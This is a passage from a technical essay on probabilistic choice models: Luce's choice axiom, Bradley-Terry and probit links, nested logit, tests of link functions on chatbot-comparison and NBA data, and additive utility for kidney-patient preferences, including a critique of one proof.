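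Unlike the choice axiom, the weaker axiom suits group averages. In the earlier group, where half the people follow Bradley-Terry and half choose at random, the averages violate the Bradley-Terry formula but fit a mixture of logits. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show how to distinguish one logit from a mixture. When choices involve a single quantity, a mixture never produces a negative correlation between unrelated decisions, and the correlation is zero only if everyone gives that quantity the same weight. An analyst who has several answers from each person can therefore use the correlation to judge whether one logit is enough.

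Probit fails these axioms. With standard normal noise on every action, a person takes the better of two options one unit apart 76% of the time when they face that choice alone, but 79% of the time when it is half of a joint decision. Drawing separate noise for each decision fixes this but violates monotonicity. However, in the paper's example of a monotonicity violation, the two actions in the wrong order each have a probability of roughly one in ten billion, so I don't expect this to matter in practice.

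### Duplicate options

Debreu raised the classic objection to the choice axiom in 1960. In the version given in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022), a commuter takes a red bus or a train with probability 1/2 each. The city then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The commuter has no reason to take the train less often, so we would expect probabilities of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus. But the choice axiom requires the train and the red bus to stay equally likely, and the two buses are equally likely, so each option gets 1/3. With ten colours of bus, the train's share would fall to 1/11. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) regard this as the main shortcoming of Luce's model.

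The objection also applies to the argument from unrelated decisions. Decomposability places no condition on duplicates, but it still leads to multinomial logit, which gives the train and each bus a third of the passengers. Mixtures handle duplicates better. Suppose half of all commuters care mostly about speed and give the train a utility 3 higher than a bus, while the other half care mostly about the fare and give it a utility 3 lower. The train starts with half the passengers and keeps 46.7% after the blue bus arrives. Most commuters already had a strong preference, so few of those who prefer the train switch when a second bus is added.

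Pairwise data would not reveal the problem in Debreu's example. Each pair splits evenly, and Bradley-Terry fits that perfectly with three equal utilities. It appears in pairs once one of the similar options is slightly better than the other, as with the bicycle and the bell. The three experiments that He and Natenzon use against strong stochastic transitivity also contradict the product rule, and by wide margins:

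| Experiment | First two probabilities | Third, by the product rule | Third, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles (Tversky and Russo) | 0.50 and 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Lotteries (Soltani and colleagues) | about 0.50 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Frog calls (Lea and Ryan) | 0.63 and 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

### Decoys and other context effects

In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its probability from the option it resembles. Debreu's example is an extreme case. In the *attraction effect*, a new option increases the probability of choosing the option it resembles. Suppose patient B has two dependents and would gain 20 years of life from the kidney, and a person chooses patient A over B 70% of the time. We then add a decoy patient who also has two dependents but would gain only 18 years. The person almost never picks the decoy, but it makes B look better by comparison, and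 B's share rises from 30% to 40%.

This violates the choice axiom, since the probability of choosing A falls relative to that of choosing B. It also violates regularity, so no distribution over rankings could produce it. Correlated noise can explain the similarity effect but not this one. Kovach and Tserenjigmid cite violations of regularity that Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers described in people in 2006 and that Shafir, Waite and Smith found in animals in 2002.

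Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) work with a neural account called *normalization*, in which the brain scales its response to each option by the value of everything on offer. They cite an experiment by Louie, Khaw and Glimcher that confirmed several of its predictions. They also cite a study by Webb, Glimcher and Louie in which it explained choices better than multinomial probit, a model that already lets the ratios vary. (Glimcher is an author of all three papers, so confirmation from another group would carry more weight.)

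It is harder to tell how badly the axiom fails in ordinary choices, where nobody has added a near-duplicate or a decoy, because ratios of small probabilities are difficult to estimate. If the strengths are 28, 12 and 3, then out of 100 choices from the three-way menu we expect about 28 for B and 7 for C. A 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 1.7 to 9, which includes both the ratio of 4 that the axiom requires and the ratio of 2.5 from the earlier example that violates it. Luce calculated that a reliable test would take several thousand observations.

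### Keeping the ratios within groups

One reply is to keep the choice axiom where it is plausible. Kovach and Tserenjigmid call two options *similar* if the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. They can then split the choice axiom into two conditions on what happens to the ratio of a to b when a third option x joins the menu:

1. The ratio stays the same if x is similar to both a and b, or to neither.
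2. The ratio stays the same if x is similar to one of them but not the other.

Debreu's example contradicts only the second. Adding the blue bus, which is similar to the red bus but not to the train, changes the odds of choosing the red bus over the train from 1:1 to 1:2. Adding the train to a menu of two buses leaves the buses equally likely to be chosen.

If we drop the second condition and keep the first, similarity becomes transitive, so the options fall into separate groups. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, as long as some three options are all dissimilar to one another, the choice probabilities must have the form

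p(a | M) = [w(G) / Σ w(H)] × [v(a) / Σ v(b)].

Here G is the part of a's group that is on the menu, the first sum runs over all the groups present, and the second runs over the options in G. The person in effect chooses a group by one logit rule and then an option within it by another. For the commuter, we can give the train a weight of 1 and the buses, as a group, a weight of 1 whether they come in one colour or two. The train then keeps half the passengers.

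*Nested logit*, which applied economists have used since the 1970s, is the special case in which a group's weight is a power of its total strength, w(G) = (Σ v(b))^η with η > 0. If the two buses each have strength 1 and the train has weight 1, then each option has a one-third share when η = 1. The train's share rises to 41% when η = 0.5 and approaches one half as η approaches 0.

Textbooks usually describe nested logit by two properties. Ratios within a group are constant, and the odds between two groups don't depend on a third. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that these properties hold for any weights w, so the power form needs a further axiom, which makes a group's appeal depend on its total strength. This axiom would rule out, for example, a shop display in which one eye-catching but unpopular product draws customers to a whole shelf.

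Nested logit also handles the example of the bicycle and the pony, where all the choices are pairwise. Let the plain bicycle and the pony have strength 1, the bicycle with the bell have strength 49, and η be 0.1 for bicycles. The child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one with probability 0.98, but chooses it over the pony with probability only 0.60, since 49^0.1 is about 1.5. With the same strengths, Bradley-Terry would give 0.98 for both.

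Nested logit can even violate regularity when η is above 1. Suppose a has strength 1, a rival from another group has weight 9, and η = 2 for a's group. The person chooses a with probability 0.10. Adding a second option just like a raises this probability to 0.15, because the group's weight grows from 1 to 4 and a gets half of the group's new share of 4/13. Economists often rule out values of η above 1 to keep the model within random utility. But Kovach and Tserenjigmid report that when Batley and Hess (2016) estimated nested logit without this restriction, the best-fitting values were consistent with violations of regularity.

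Kovach and Tserenjigmid give a method for finding the groups from choice data, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on intuition. The model can still fail to fit the data, because it requires that among any three options, at least one pair keeps its ratio when the third joins the menu. The shares of 65%, 25% and 10% also fail this test. All three ratios differ from those in the pairs, so no grouping of A, B and C can fit them. The requirement no longer applies if options can belong to several groups at once, as in the *cross-nested logit* models that some researchers prefer. With unrestricted groups and parameters, these models can fit any choice probabilities.

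### The axiom as a local approximation

A more modest defence is that the choice axiom can be a good approximation over a limited range even if it is false in general. If the options in a study all belong to one group, nested logit reduces to multinomial logit and the axiom holds exactly. Kidney patients described by the same few features are closer to being a single group than buses and trains are, though some pairs of patients will still be more alike than others.

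The defence also has a mathematical version. If σ is smooth and not flat at zero, the choice of curve hardly matters when the probabilities are close to one half, because every transitivity law is then close to addition, with r ⊕ s approximately r + s − 1/2. The table gives p(a,c) for three curves when p(a,b) and p(b,c) are equal.

| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
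| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.808 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.9995 | 0.975 |

So Bradley-Terry is safe for predicting close calls from other close calls, provided that some utility-difference model is true. The errors build up over longer chains. If ten links each have probability 0.55, the probability of choosing the first option over the last is 0.88 with the logistic curve, 0.90 with the normal and 0.82 with the Cauchy. Similar options can also cause errors even when the pairwise probabilities are close to one half. In Debreu's example every pair is at exactly one half, and the axiom still predicts the wrong vehicle for a sixth of the commuters.

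## Noise distributions and the probit model

The choice axiom leads to the logistic curve but doesn't explain why choices vary. Three decades earlier, psychologists had proposed that each option has a fixed utility, but a random error changes how good the option seems each time a person considers it. The person picks whichever option seems best at that moment, so the distribution of the errors determines the link function.

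### From errors to a link

Let ε_a be the error on option a, and suppose that all errors are independent and come from the same distribution. The person chooses a over b when u(a) + ε_a is larger than u(b) + ε_b, so

p(a,b) = P(ε_b − ε_a < u(a) − u(b)) = σ(u(a) − u(b)),

where σ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two errors. Swapping two such errors leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged, so σ is symmetric and complementarity holds automatically.

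If the errors are normal with variance s², their difference is normal with variance 2s², and p(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (s√2)). The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can set s = 1/√2, which gives the probit model. In the running example, the utility differences are Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842. They sum to 1.366, so p(A,C) = Φ(1.366) = 0.914.

The *Gumbel* distribution, also called the double exponential, is a lopsided bell curve with distribution function exp(−e^−x). Let D = u(a) − u(b). If ε_a takes the value x, then a wins when ε_b is below x + D, which has probability exp(−e^−(x+D)). Averaging over x, whose density is e^−x exp(−e^−x), gives

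p(a,b) = ∫ exp(−e^−(x+D)) e^−x exp(−e^−x) dx.

Substituting t = e^−x turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^−D)) from 0 to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^−D). This is the Bradley-Terry model, and p(A,C) is 0.903.

*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) uses a more intuitive version for whole rankings. If T is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, then −ln T has a Gumbel distribution. With v(a) = e^(u(a)), the option with the largest u(a) − ln T_a is the one with the smallest T_a/v(a). So we can imagine that each patient has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, v(a) times an hour on average, and the person chooses the patient whose clock rings first. If A, B and C have strengths of 28, 12 and 3, A's clock rings first with probability 28/43, or 0.651. Removing C's clock does not change the odds that A's rings before B's, so the choice axiom holds.

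### Thurstone's reasons for normal errors

The normal version comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He was interested in how people compare things like weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He denied that normality was an assumption. He argued that because we have no independent access to the psychological scale, we may define it as the scale on which the perceived values of any one specimen are normally distributed.

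This works for a single specimen, because stretching and compressing the scale can make any continuous distribution normal. But the same scale has to work for every specimen, and one that makes one distribution normal may leave another skewed. Thurstone recognised that this makes the definition testable. He wrote that the normal curve gave scale values that agreed very closely with the data, whereas a rectangular distribution would produce large discrepancies. He admitted he had no proof that the normal curve fitted best, and suggested trying triangular and other shapes. He also accepted that normality is a real assumption when the judgements come from a group, though a safe one unless prejudices split the group.

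His general equation allows each option its own standard deviation s_a, and allows the errors to have a correlation r:

p(a,b) = Φ( (u(a) − u(b)) / √(s_a² + s_b² − 2r s_a s_b) )

Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, sets r to zero and makes all the standard deviations equal. He explained that r could be positive, because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, or negative, because one unusually fine sample may make the other look worse. He thought zero was a safe assumption for complex specimens such as handwriting. He was less confident about equal standard deviations, and recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

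The probit model requires slightly weaker assumptions than Case V, because the equation's denominator is also constant if the standard deviations are equal and every pair has the same correlation. The model fails when the denominator varies from pair to pair, as it does for the two bicycles and the pony. Unequal standard deviations alone can cause this. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three stimuli in which the middle one beats the lowest, and the highest beats the middle one, 71% of the time each, although the gap between the upper two is only two thirds of the gap between the lower two. Standard deviations of 9, 6 and 4, from lowest to highest, with gaps of 6 and 4, would produce these figures. The highest would then beat the lowest 84.5% of the time, but Case V predicts 86.6%. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* proposes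 a criterion for deciding whether a data set requires unequal standard deviations.

### How much data would separate the two curves

The predictions for p(A,C), 0.914 and 0.903, differ by 0.0108. To distinguish them with a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, this gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The variance of a single choice is about 0.083 at these probabilities, so we need

n ≈ 2.8² × 0.083 / 0.0108² ≈ 5,600

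comparisons of A with C. (A more careful calculation gives about 5,700 if Bradley-Terry is the null hypothesis and 5,500 if probit is.) This assumes that we already know p(A,B) and p(B,C) exactly. If we have to estimate all three probabilities, we need more than 10,000 comparisons for each pair.

More lopsided pairs make the two models somewhat easier to tell apart. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.95, the probability that c beats a is about 0.0028 under Bradley-Terry and 0.0005 under probit, and around 2,600 comparisons of a with c would be enough. But a participant who follows probit and presses the wrong button once in 200 choices would choose c more often than either model predicts. The curves differ most, in relative terms, at extreme probabilities, where careless mistakes also matter most. Luce published a table in 1959 showing that the two models' predictions for pairs are virtually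 identical.

### What choices reveal about the noise

If pairwise choices fit Bradley-Terry perfectly and come from independent, identically distributed errors, the difference between two errors must be logistic, as Adams and Messick showed in 1957. The errors themselves need not be Gumbel, because Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other errors also have logistic differences.

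The easiest example to check is reversing the sign of every error. This changes ε_b − ε_a to ε_a − ε_b, which has the same distribution. Reversed Gumbel errors, whose long tail is on the left instead of the right, therefore produce the same pairwise choices as Gumbel errors, but different choices from larger menus.

| Errors | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | A, B, C from the three-way menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
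| Gumbel | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 0.651, 0.279, 0.070 |
| Mirrored Gumbel | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 0.682, 0.284, 0.034 |

With mirrored errors, the person in effect eliminates the worst patient by multinomial logit, using strengths of 1/28, 1/12 and 1/3, and then chooses between the other two. No number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish the two kinds of error, but about 320 choices from the three-way menu would be enough, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

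Yellott proved that Gumbel errors are the only independent, identically distributed errors that satisfy the choice axiom for both pairs and triples. His theorem is about all the choice probabilities a model allows as the utilities vary, so it does not imply that one table of probabilities for three patients would identify the noise.

Its proof uses the *characteristic function*, which records the averages of cos(tX) and sin(tX) for every frequency t and fully determines the distribution of an error X. If Y is a second, independent error with the same distribution, then

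average of cos(t(X − Y)) = (average of cos tX)² + (average of sin tX)².

Pairwise choices depend only on the left-hand side, so they determine the sum of the two squares but not how it divides between them. Choices from triples supply the missing information if the sum is never zero at any frequency, a condition that normal and Gumbel errors both meet. Yellott conjectured that triples would be enough even without this condition, but later gave a counterexample in a follow-up note, with two different error distributions that give the same choice probabilities on all menus of up to three options. Choices from menus of unlimited size always determine the distribution up to location and scale.

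Normal errors are an exception, because choices between pairs are enough to identify them. A theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent errors is normal, both errors are normal.

### Duplicating the whole menu

Yellott also found a condition much weaker than the choice axiom that singles out Gumbel errors. Suppose we offer someone k identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk, and they take one cup. It seems reasonable that the probability of taking a cup of coffee should not depend on k. Yellott calls this *invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set*, and proves that among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors satisfy it.

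To see why Gumbel errors work, give each cup its own error. The best cup of coffee then has the largest of k errors. For Gumbel errors, the largest of k has distribution function

exp(−e^−x)^k = exp(−e^−(x − ln k)),

which is the original distribution moved to the right by ln k. Every drink moves by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The largest of k normal errors also moves to the right, but its spread shrinks, so differences in utility matter more. If someone with normal errors chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time, offering ten cups of each raises this to about 82%.

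The condition avoids Debreu's objection about the buses because it duplicates every option equally. But I think the assumption of separate errors is hard to defend. If the cups are indistinguishable, a person's passing mood should affect every cup of coffee alike. The k errors would then be identical, their maximum would equal any one of them, and every noise distribution would satisfy the condition. So the condition singles out Gumbel errors only if the errors are separate, which is least plausible for duplicates.

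*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) gives a different reason not to expect the condition to hold in competitions. A competitor who wins through occasional very good days would gain more from being copied than a consistent one would.

### Links that independent errors cannot produce

We can also start with a link and ask whether any errors produce it. Ewerhart and Serena (2025), in *On the (Im-)Possibility of Representing Probability Distributions as a Difference of IID Noise Terms*, study which distributions can be the difference between two independent errors with the same distribution. The normal, logistic and Cauchy distributions can. So can the triangular distribution, which is the difference between two uniform errors, and the Laplace distribution, which is the difference between two exponential errors. Any symmetric distribution qualifies if it is *infinitely divisible*, meaning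 that for every n it is the distribution of a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms.

The difference between two such errors cannot be uniformly distributed. A uniform difference would make p(a,b) rise linearly with the utility difference until it reaches 1. But the right-hand side of the equation for characteristic functions is a sum of squares, so the average of cos(tZ) cannot be negative for any difference Z between two such errors. If Z is uniform between −1 and 1, the average at t = 3π/2 is −2/(3π), or about −0.21.

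Small adjustments to the straight line do not help. Ewerhart and Serena show that a density on the interval from −1 to 1 still fails if it stays between 1/3 and 2/3 (the uniform density is 1/2). They also rule out every density that is strictly concave wherever it is positive, and every density on a bounded interval that never falls as we move away from zero. A nonnegative average at every frequency is necessary, but their examples show that it is not sufficient. They found many economics papers that assume a uniform difference, and very few mention the problem.

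The axioms for utility differences are therefore more permissive than the noise account. A link that is 99% the straight-line rule and 1% the normal curve is continuous, symmetric and strictly increasing everywhere, so it satisfies every condition in the utility-difference theorem. But the average of cos(tZ) is still about −0.21 at t = 3π/2, so no independent, identically distributed errors can produce this link. Dependent errors might produce it; for example, the difference between two uniform errors is itself uniform if one error is always the negative of the other. And because any utility-difference model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, some distribution over rankings fits its pairwise probabilities for up to five options.

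### Is there an axiom for the normal curve?

The logistic curve follows from the choice axiom, or from the product rule if we have only choices between pairs. No comparable condition seems to give the normal curve. Thurstone made normality part of the definition of his scale, and Yellott's condition on duplicated menus excludes it. Cousins and colleagues list probit regression among the special cases that stricter assumptions produce, but their three axioms for utility differences do not determine the curve. We could require that p(a,c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(a,b)) + Φ⁻¹(p(b,c))), but this would assume the formula we want to derive.

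The known derivations of probit rest on an assumption about noise. The usual defence is the central limit theorem, which implies that an error is approximately normal if it is the sum of many small, independent influences. Gumbel errors have a similar defence. Fisher and Tippett showed in 1928 that the Gumbel is one of three possible limiting distributions for the largest of many random draws, so it would be a natural choice if an option's appeal depended on the single best thing that came to mind about it. Both defences are hard to check because they concern what happens before the choice.

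### Testing a given link

We can still test whether pairwise data fit some utility-difference model with a particular link. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for this. For n options, they put the true choice probabilities in a table P and compare it with the table F(w) that a given link implies for utilities w. The distance from the model is

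min over w of (1/n) √( Σ (P_ij − F(w)_ij)² ).

When the data cover every pair, this distance is close to the best-fitting model's root-mean-square error, so a value of 0.05 means the model's predictions are typically off by about five percentage points.

The test splits the comparisons in half and uses one half to estimate the utilities. These give a predicted probability q for each pair. If the first option wins Z of the pair's k comparisons in the other half, the test computes

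Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2qZ/k + q².

The average value of this expression is (p − q)², where p is the true probability. Squaring the difference between Z/k and q would overstate the misfit because it would include sampling error. The test sums the expression over all pairs and rejects the model if the total exceeds a threshold. In practice, Makur and Singh set the threshold by simulating data from the model many times and taking the 95th percentile.

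With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest distance that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), and the proposed test achieves this rate. For 100 options with ten comparisons per pair, 1/√(nk) is about 0.03, although the theorem does not give the constant of proportionality. A single pair's frequency has a standard error of up to 0.16 in such data, so pooling the pairs helps a great deal. When the data cover only some of the pairs, the known upper and lower bounds on the detectable distance no longer match.

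Even so, the test would need a lot of data, with nk on the order of 10,000 or more, to tell probit from Bradley-Terry. With the utilities suitably rescaled, the logistic and normal curves never differ by more than 0.01, so the distance between a probit model and the nearest Bradley-Terry model is below 0.01.

Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare two chatbots' responses to the same prompt. They began with the five chatbots that appeared most often and worked up to 21, repeating the test on different random splits of the data. Both Bradley-Terry and probit fitted well with few chatbots. The proportion of splits that exceeded the threshold rose from about 10% with few chatbots to around 60% with 21. Makur and Singh suggest that groups of about nine are small enough to model accurately. However, the test becomes more sensitive as n grows, so some of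 the increase in rejections may reflect better detection rather than worse fit. They used at most 200 comparisons per pair, so nk was no more than 4,200, which makes it unsurprising that the results did not favour either curve.

Makur and Singh also tested both models on results for the 12 NBA teams with the most games since 2002. The models were consistent with the data over short periods, but the test increasingly rejected them as more seasons were included. Makur and Singh conclude that one fixed score per team cannot represent its strength over many years.

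These rejections do not show that the link is wrong, because the model could have failed for other reasons. In both data sets, Makur and Singh kept track of order, separating a chatbot's results when its response came first from those when it came second, and a team's home games from its away games. Every utility-difference model satisfies complementarity and therefore treats the two orders alike. A home advantage or a preference for the first response would count against the model whatever the link, as would cycles or changing utilities.

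## Assumptions about features

None of the axioms so far uses any information about what the patients are like, so they imply nothing about a patient who has not yet appeared in a comparison. To predict choices about new patients, we need assumptions about features. Each option is now a list of features, such as years gained and number of dependents, and we keep the three axioms that give p(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)). The question is when utility is a sum with one term per feature:

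u(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + u_d(a_d)

Statisticians call this a *generalized additive model*. Each term is a curve that an analyst can plot and show to the person whose choices it describes. For someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the curve for dependents is a single step. An additive model can also be learned from much less data. With one patient as the zero point, the 81 possible patients in the first kidney data set have 80 utilities to learn if we assume nothing about features. An additive model has only 8, two for each of the four features.

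### Combining two changes

Suppose patient a′ differs from patient a in one feature, a″ differs from a in another, and a‴ has both changes. Cousins and colleagues propose an axiom, *noninteractive compositionality*, under which p(a,a‴) must be a function of p(a,a′) and p(a,a″). For example, if a patient with five extra years to gain is chosen over the original patient 70% of the time, and one with an extra dependent is chosen 60% of the time, these two figures should determine how often a patient with both advantages is chosen over the original. If utility is additive and the link is logistic, the odds multiply to 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, a probability of 0.78.

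They prove that this axiom and the three earlier ones together make utility additive. They interpret the result as a two-stage account of how people decide. A person first applies an *editing rule* to each feature, perhaps ignoring it, cutting it off at a threshold or giving less weight to each extra unit, and then combines the edited values. They present the earlier axioms as ideals for everybody, but not this one, and they accept that it may hold for a person at some times and not at others.

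### A utility that is not a sum

The axiom as printed does not imply an additive utility. Suppose there are two features, x and y, both positive, and a person follows Bradley-Terry with strength v = x + y. We could think of x as the years of life a patient would gain and y as the years of care their children would gain, with the odds proportional to the totals. Starting from a patient at (1,1), whose strength is 2, the changes work out as follows:

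| Patient | Strength | Odds over (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 4 | 2 |
| (1,2) | 3 | 1.5 |
| (3,2) | 5 | 2.5 |

The last figure is 2 + 1.5 − 1, and the same rule works from any starting point, because

(x′ + y′)/(x + y) = (x′ + y)/(x + y) + (x + y′)/(x + y) − 1.

So the effect of both changes is always a function of their separate effects, as the axiom requires. The other three axioms hold too. Bradley-Terry satisfies complementarity and has a transitivity law, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1 occurs because x + y can be any positive number.

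But the utility is ln(x + y), which is not a sum of a term for x and a term for y. Raising x from 1 to 3 adds 0.69 to utility when y is 1 but only 0.51 when y is 2. We can't make the theorem hold by choosing a different utility, because the choice probabilities determine u up to its unit and zero point.

The error is in a lemma near the end of the proof. Two routes lead from a to a‴, one through a′ and one through a″. The proof correctly writes the total utility difference as the average over the two routes, but then equates the sum of their first steps with the sum of their second steps "because of symmetry". In the example, the first steps add up to ln 2 + ln 1.5 = 1.10 and the second steps to ln(5/3) + ln(5/4) = 0.73. The axiom also applies in reverse, starting from a‴ and undoing each change, but it then uses different probabilities, so the equality doesn't follow. Cousins and colleagues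 make the same step in the preprint and in the ICLR version.

They also describe the axiom as weaker than additive utility. The example shows that it is weaker even when the other axioms hold, whereas the theorem would imply that the two are equivalent.

We can work out how much weaker it is. With two features that always matter and a smooth utility, the printed axiom allows exactly two forms:

u = f(x) + g(y) or u = k ln(f(x) + g(y)).

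To see why, suppose a tiny increase in x raises utility u by δ when the second feature is y. By the axiom, the same increase at y′ raises utility by Mδ, where the factor M depends only on the utility difference t between (x,y′) and (x,y). If we move from y to y′ and then to y″, the factors multiply while the utility differences add. So M(t₁ + t₂) = M(t₁)M(t₂), which means M(t) = e^(ct) for some constant c. If c = 0, the effect of x does not depend on y, and utility is a sum. Otherwise, the effect of x on e^(−cu) does not depend on y, so e^(−cu) is a sum and u is a multiple of its logarithm.

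### A condition that closes the gap

The result that Cousins and colleagues wanted follows from a stronger condition, the *shared-value condition*. It requires that when two options differ in only one feature, the probability of choosing one over the other does not depend on the values they share. The example violates this condition because a patient with x = 1 is chosen over one with x = 3 with probability 2/6 = 1/3 when both have y = 1, but with probability 6/14 = 3/7 when both have y = 5.

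Given the three axioms for utility differences, the proof is short. Changing one feature at a time turns a reference patient into patient a. Each step compares two patients who differ in a single feature, so by the condition, the change in utility depends only on that feature's old and new values. The total change is then a sum with one term per feature. Conversely, if utility is such a sum, the terms for the shared features cancel and the condition holds.

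The condition is that two choice probabilities are equal, so it is easy to state as an experiment. Distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 3/7 takes about 400 choices from each pair, at 5% significance and 80% power. Like Ryan's stochastic symmetry, the condition can also be tested on pooled data. But existing surveys are not well designed for testing it. Only 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs in the first kidney data set differ in exactly one feature. Cousins and colleagues had around 383 usable responses per participant, drawn roughly evenly from all pairs, so we would expect fewer than 40 per participant to be useful here.

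The test also doesn't require a link. An analyst who assumes one can find an interaction that isn't there. Suppose two separate changes each win 84.1% of the time against the original patient, and the two together win 97.7%. On the probit scale these are utility gains of 1, 1 and 2, so the effects add. On the log-odds scale they are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, and someone fitting a logistic model would report that the features reinforce each other.

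Another way to close the gap is to keep the printed axiom and assume that each feature can produce every choice probability on its own. In the logarithmic form, f(x) + g(y) would then have to come arbitrarily close to zero as x varies, whatever y is. That is possible only if g is constant, in which case y doesn't matter. But assuming that each feature has this much influence is very strong for kidney patients. If a patient stood to gain only a week of life, no number of dependents would make most people choose that patient 99.9% of the time.

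The shared-value condition does not by itself imply additive utility. A person who tallies satisfies the condition, because a feature on which two patients tie counts for neither, but violates the transitivity law. Rules that are only partly tallies can violate that law too. Cousins and colleagues simulate a decision-maker, DM1, who gives one point to the patient who would gain more years, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. DM1 then adds standard normal noise to the difference in points.

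If three patients differ only in that they would gain 30, 20 and 10 years, DM1 chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third with the same probability, Φ(1) = 0.84. In a second triple, all three patients would gain the same number of years, but the first has dependents and a long wait, the second has only dependents, and the third has neither. DM1 again chooses each patient over the next with probability 0.84, but chooses the first over the third with probability Φ(2) = 0.98. A transitivity law would determine the third probability from the other two, so none fits both triples. An additive model can reproduce DM1's thresholds for dependents and waiting, but it can only approximate how DM1 responds to years gained.

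### Additive conjoint measurement

Psychologists and economists studied additive utility long before this, using rankings instead of choice probabilities. In *additive conjoint measurement*, we observe only how a person ranks combinations of features, and ask whether some score s(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) reproduces the ranking. Debreu answered this in 1960 using topological assumptions, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave an algebraic answer in 1964.

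Their conditions are called *cancellation conditions*, because each follows from adding up inequalities between scores and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides. The simplest, usually called *independence*, is that the ranking of two options with the same y does not depend on what that y is. The next, *double cancellation*, is about trade-offs. Suppose that a person finds

- 10 years and one dependent at least as good as 15 years and none, and
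- 15 years and two dependents at least as good as 20 years and one.

The first dependent makes up for the step from 10 to 15 years, and the second for the step from 15 to 20, so 10 years and two dependents must be at least as good as 20 years and none. Luce and Tukey showed that double cancellation is enough for an additive score if the features vary finely enough for a change in one to exactly offset a change in another, and if no difference is infinitely large compared with another. The score is unique except for its unit and the zero point of each curve. When three or more features matter, Debreu's result doesn't require double cancellation, as long as the ranking by any group of features never depends on the values the options share on the other features. A finite grid of patients also requires longer cancellation conditions, and linear programming is again the practical way to check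 them all.

The person with strength x + y passes every one of these tests because their majority choices rank patients by a sum, x + y. The score s from the ranking and the utility u from the choice probabilities put the patients in the same order, but here u is the logarithm of s, so u is not additive. Independence requires only that the probabilities 1/3 and 3/7 fall on the same side of one half, whereas the shared-value condition requires them to be equal. That stronger requirement makes u itself additive, and double cancellation follows.

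The comparison also helps an analyst who finds that the shared-value condition fails. If the majority choices violate a cancellation condition, no model with one curve per feature will fit, whatever the link. If they satisfy every cancellation condition, a readable model with one curve per feature may still fit, with curves that add up to something other than utility. For the person in the example, the curves add up to the strength s, and p(a,b) = s(a)/(s(a) + s(b)).

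### When one feature changes the role of another

Features interact in some people's preferences. Cousins and colleagues fitted a model to a participant they call P4, for whom decades of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. P4's choice between two patients who differ only in decades gained would therefore depend on whether the patients have dependents, which violates the shared-value condition.

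For such cases they propose *conditionally interactive compositionality*. The analyst sets aside some *conditioning features*, and the axiom applies only to pairs of changes in the other features. They conclude that utility is still a sum, but the curve for each feature can depend on the conditioning features. With no conditioning features, this axiom reduces to the earlier one, so it has the same gap and needs the same repair. If two patients differ in only one non-conditioning feature, the probability of choosing one over the other may depend on the conditioning features they share, but not on any other value they share.

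We can picture the result as a decision tree that splits on the conditioning features and has an additive model at each leaf. For P4, the tree splits on the number of dependents. The curve for decades gained slopes upward at the leaf for no dependents and is flat at the other leaves. A continuous conditioning feature such as age would need a leaf for every value, so in practice the analyst has to divide it into ranges.

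The tree fails for people whose preferences involve interactions between features that the analyst did not condition on. Suppose a participant overlooks heavy drinking if the patient would gain 30 years of life but not if they would gain 10. A tree that splits only on dependents cannot express this. Adding conditioning features would help, but it soon weakens the model's assumptions. In the first kidney data set, one conditioning feature gives 20 unknowns, two give 44, and three give 80, the same number as with no assumption. Three conditioning features leave only one ordinary feature, so the axiom has no pair of changes to restrict.

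### Monotonicity

Everything from here on is a domain assumption. *Monotonicity* means that if patient b is at least as good as patient a on every feature, then p(a,b) ≤ 1/2. The analyst must specify beforehand which direction of each feature is better, such as fewer drinks or fewer crimes. Monotonicity is a mild requirement because it still allows a patient who is better in every respect to lose 49% of the time, and a feature to have no effect.

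In an additive model, monotonicity holds exactly when no feature's curve falls, as we can see by comparing patients who differ in only one feature. The assumption is very plausible for years of life gained. It would fail for body weight on a scale from severely underweight to severely obese, because most people would presumably favour a patient near the middle. The curve for weight would rise and then fall, and a model that forced it to be monotone would give the wrong scores to patients at one end of the scale.

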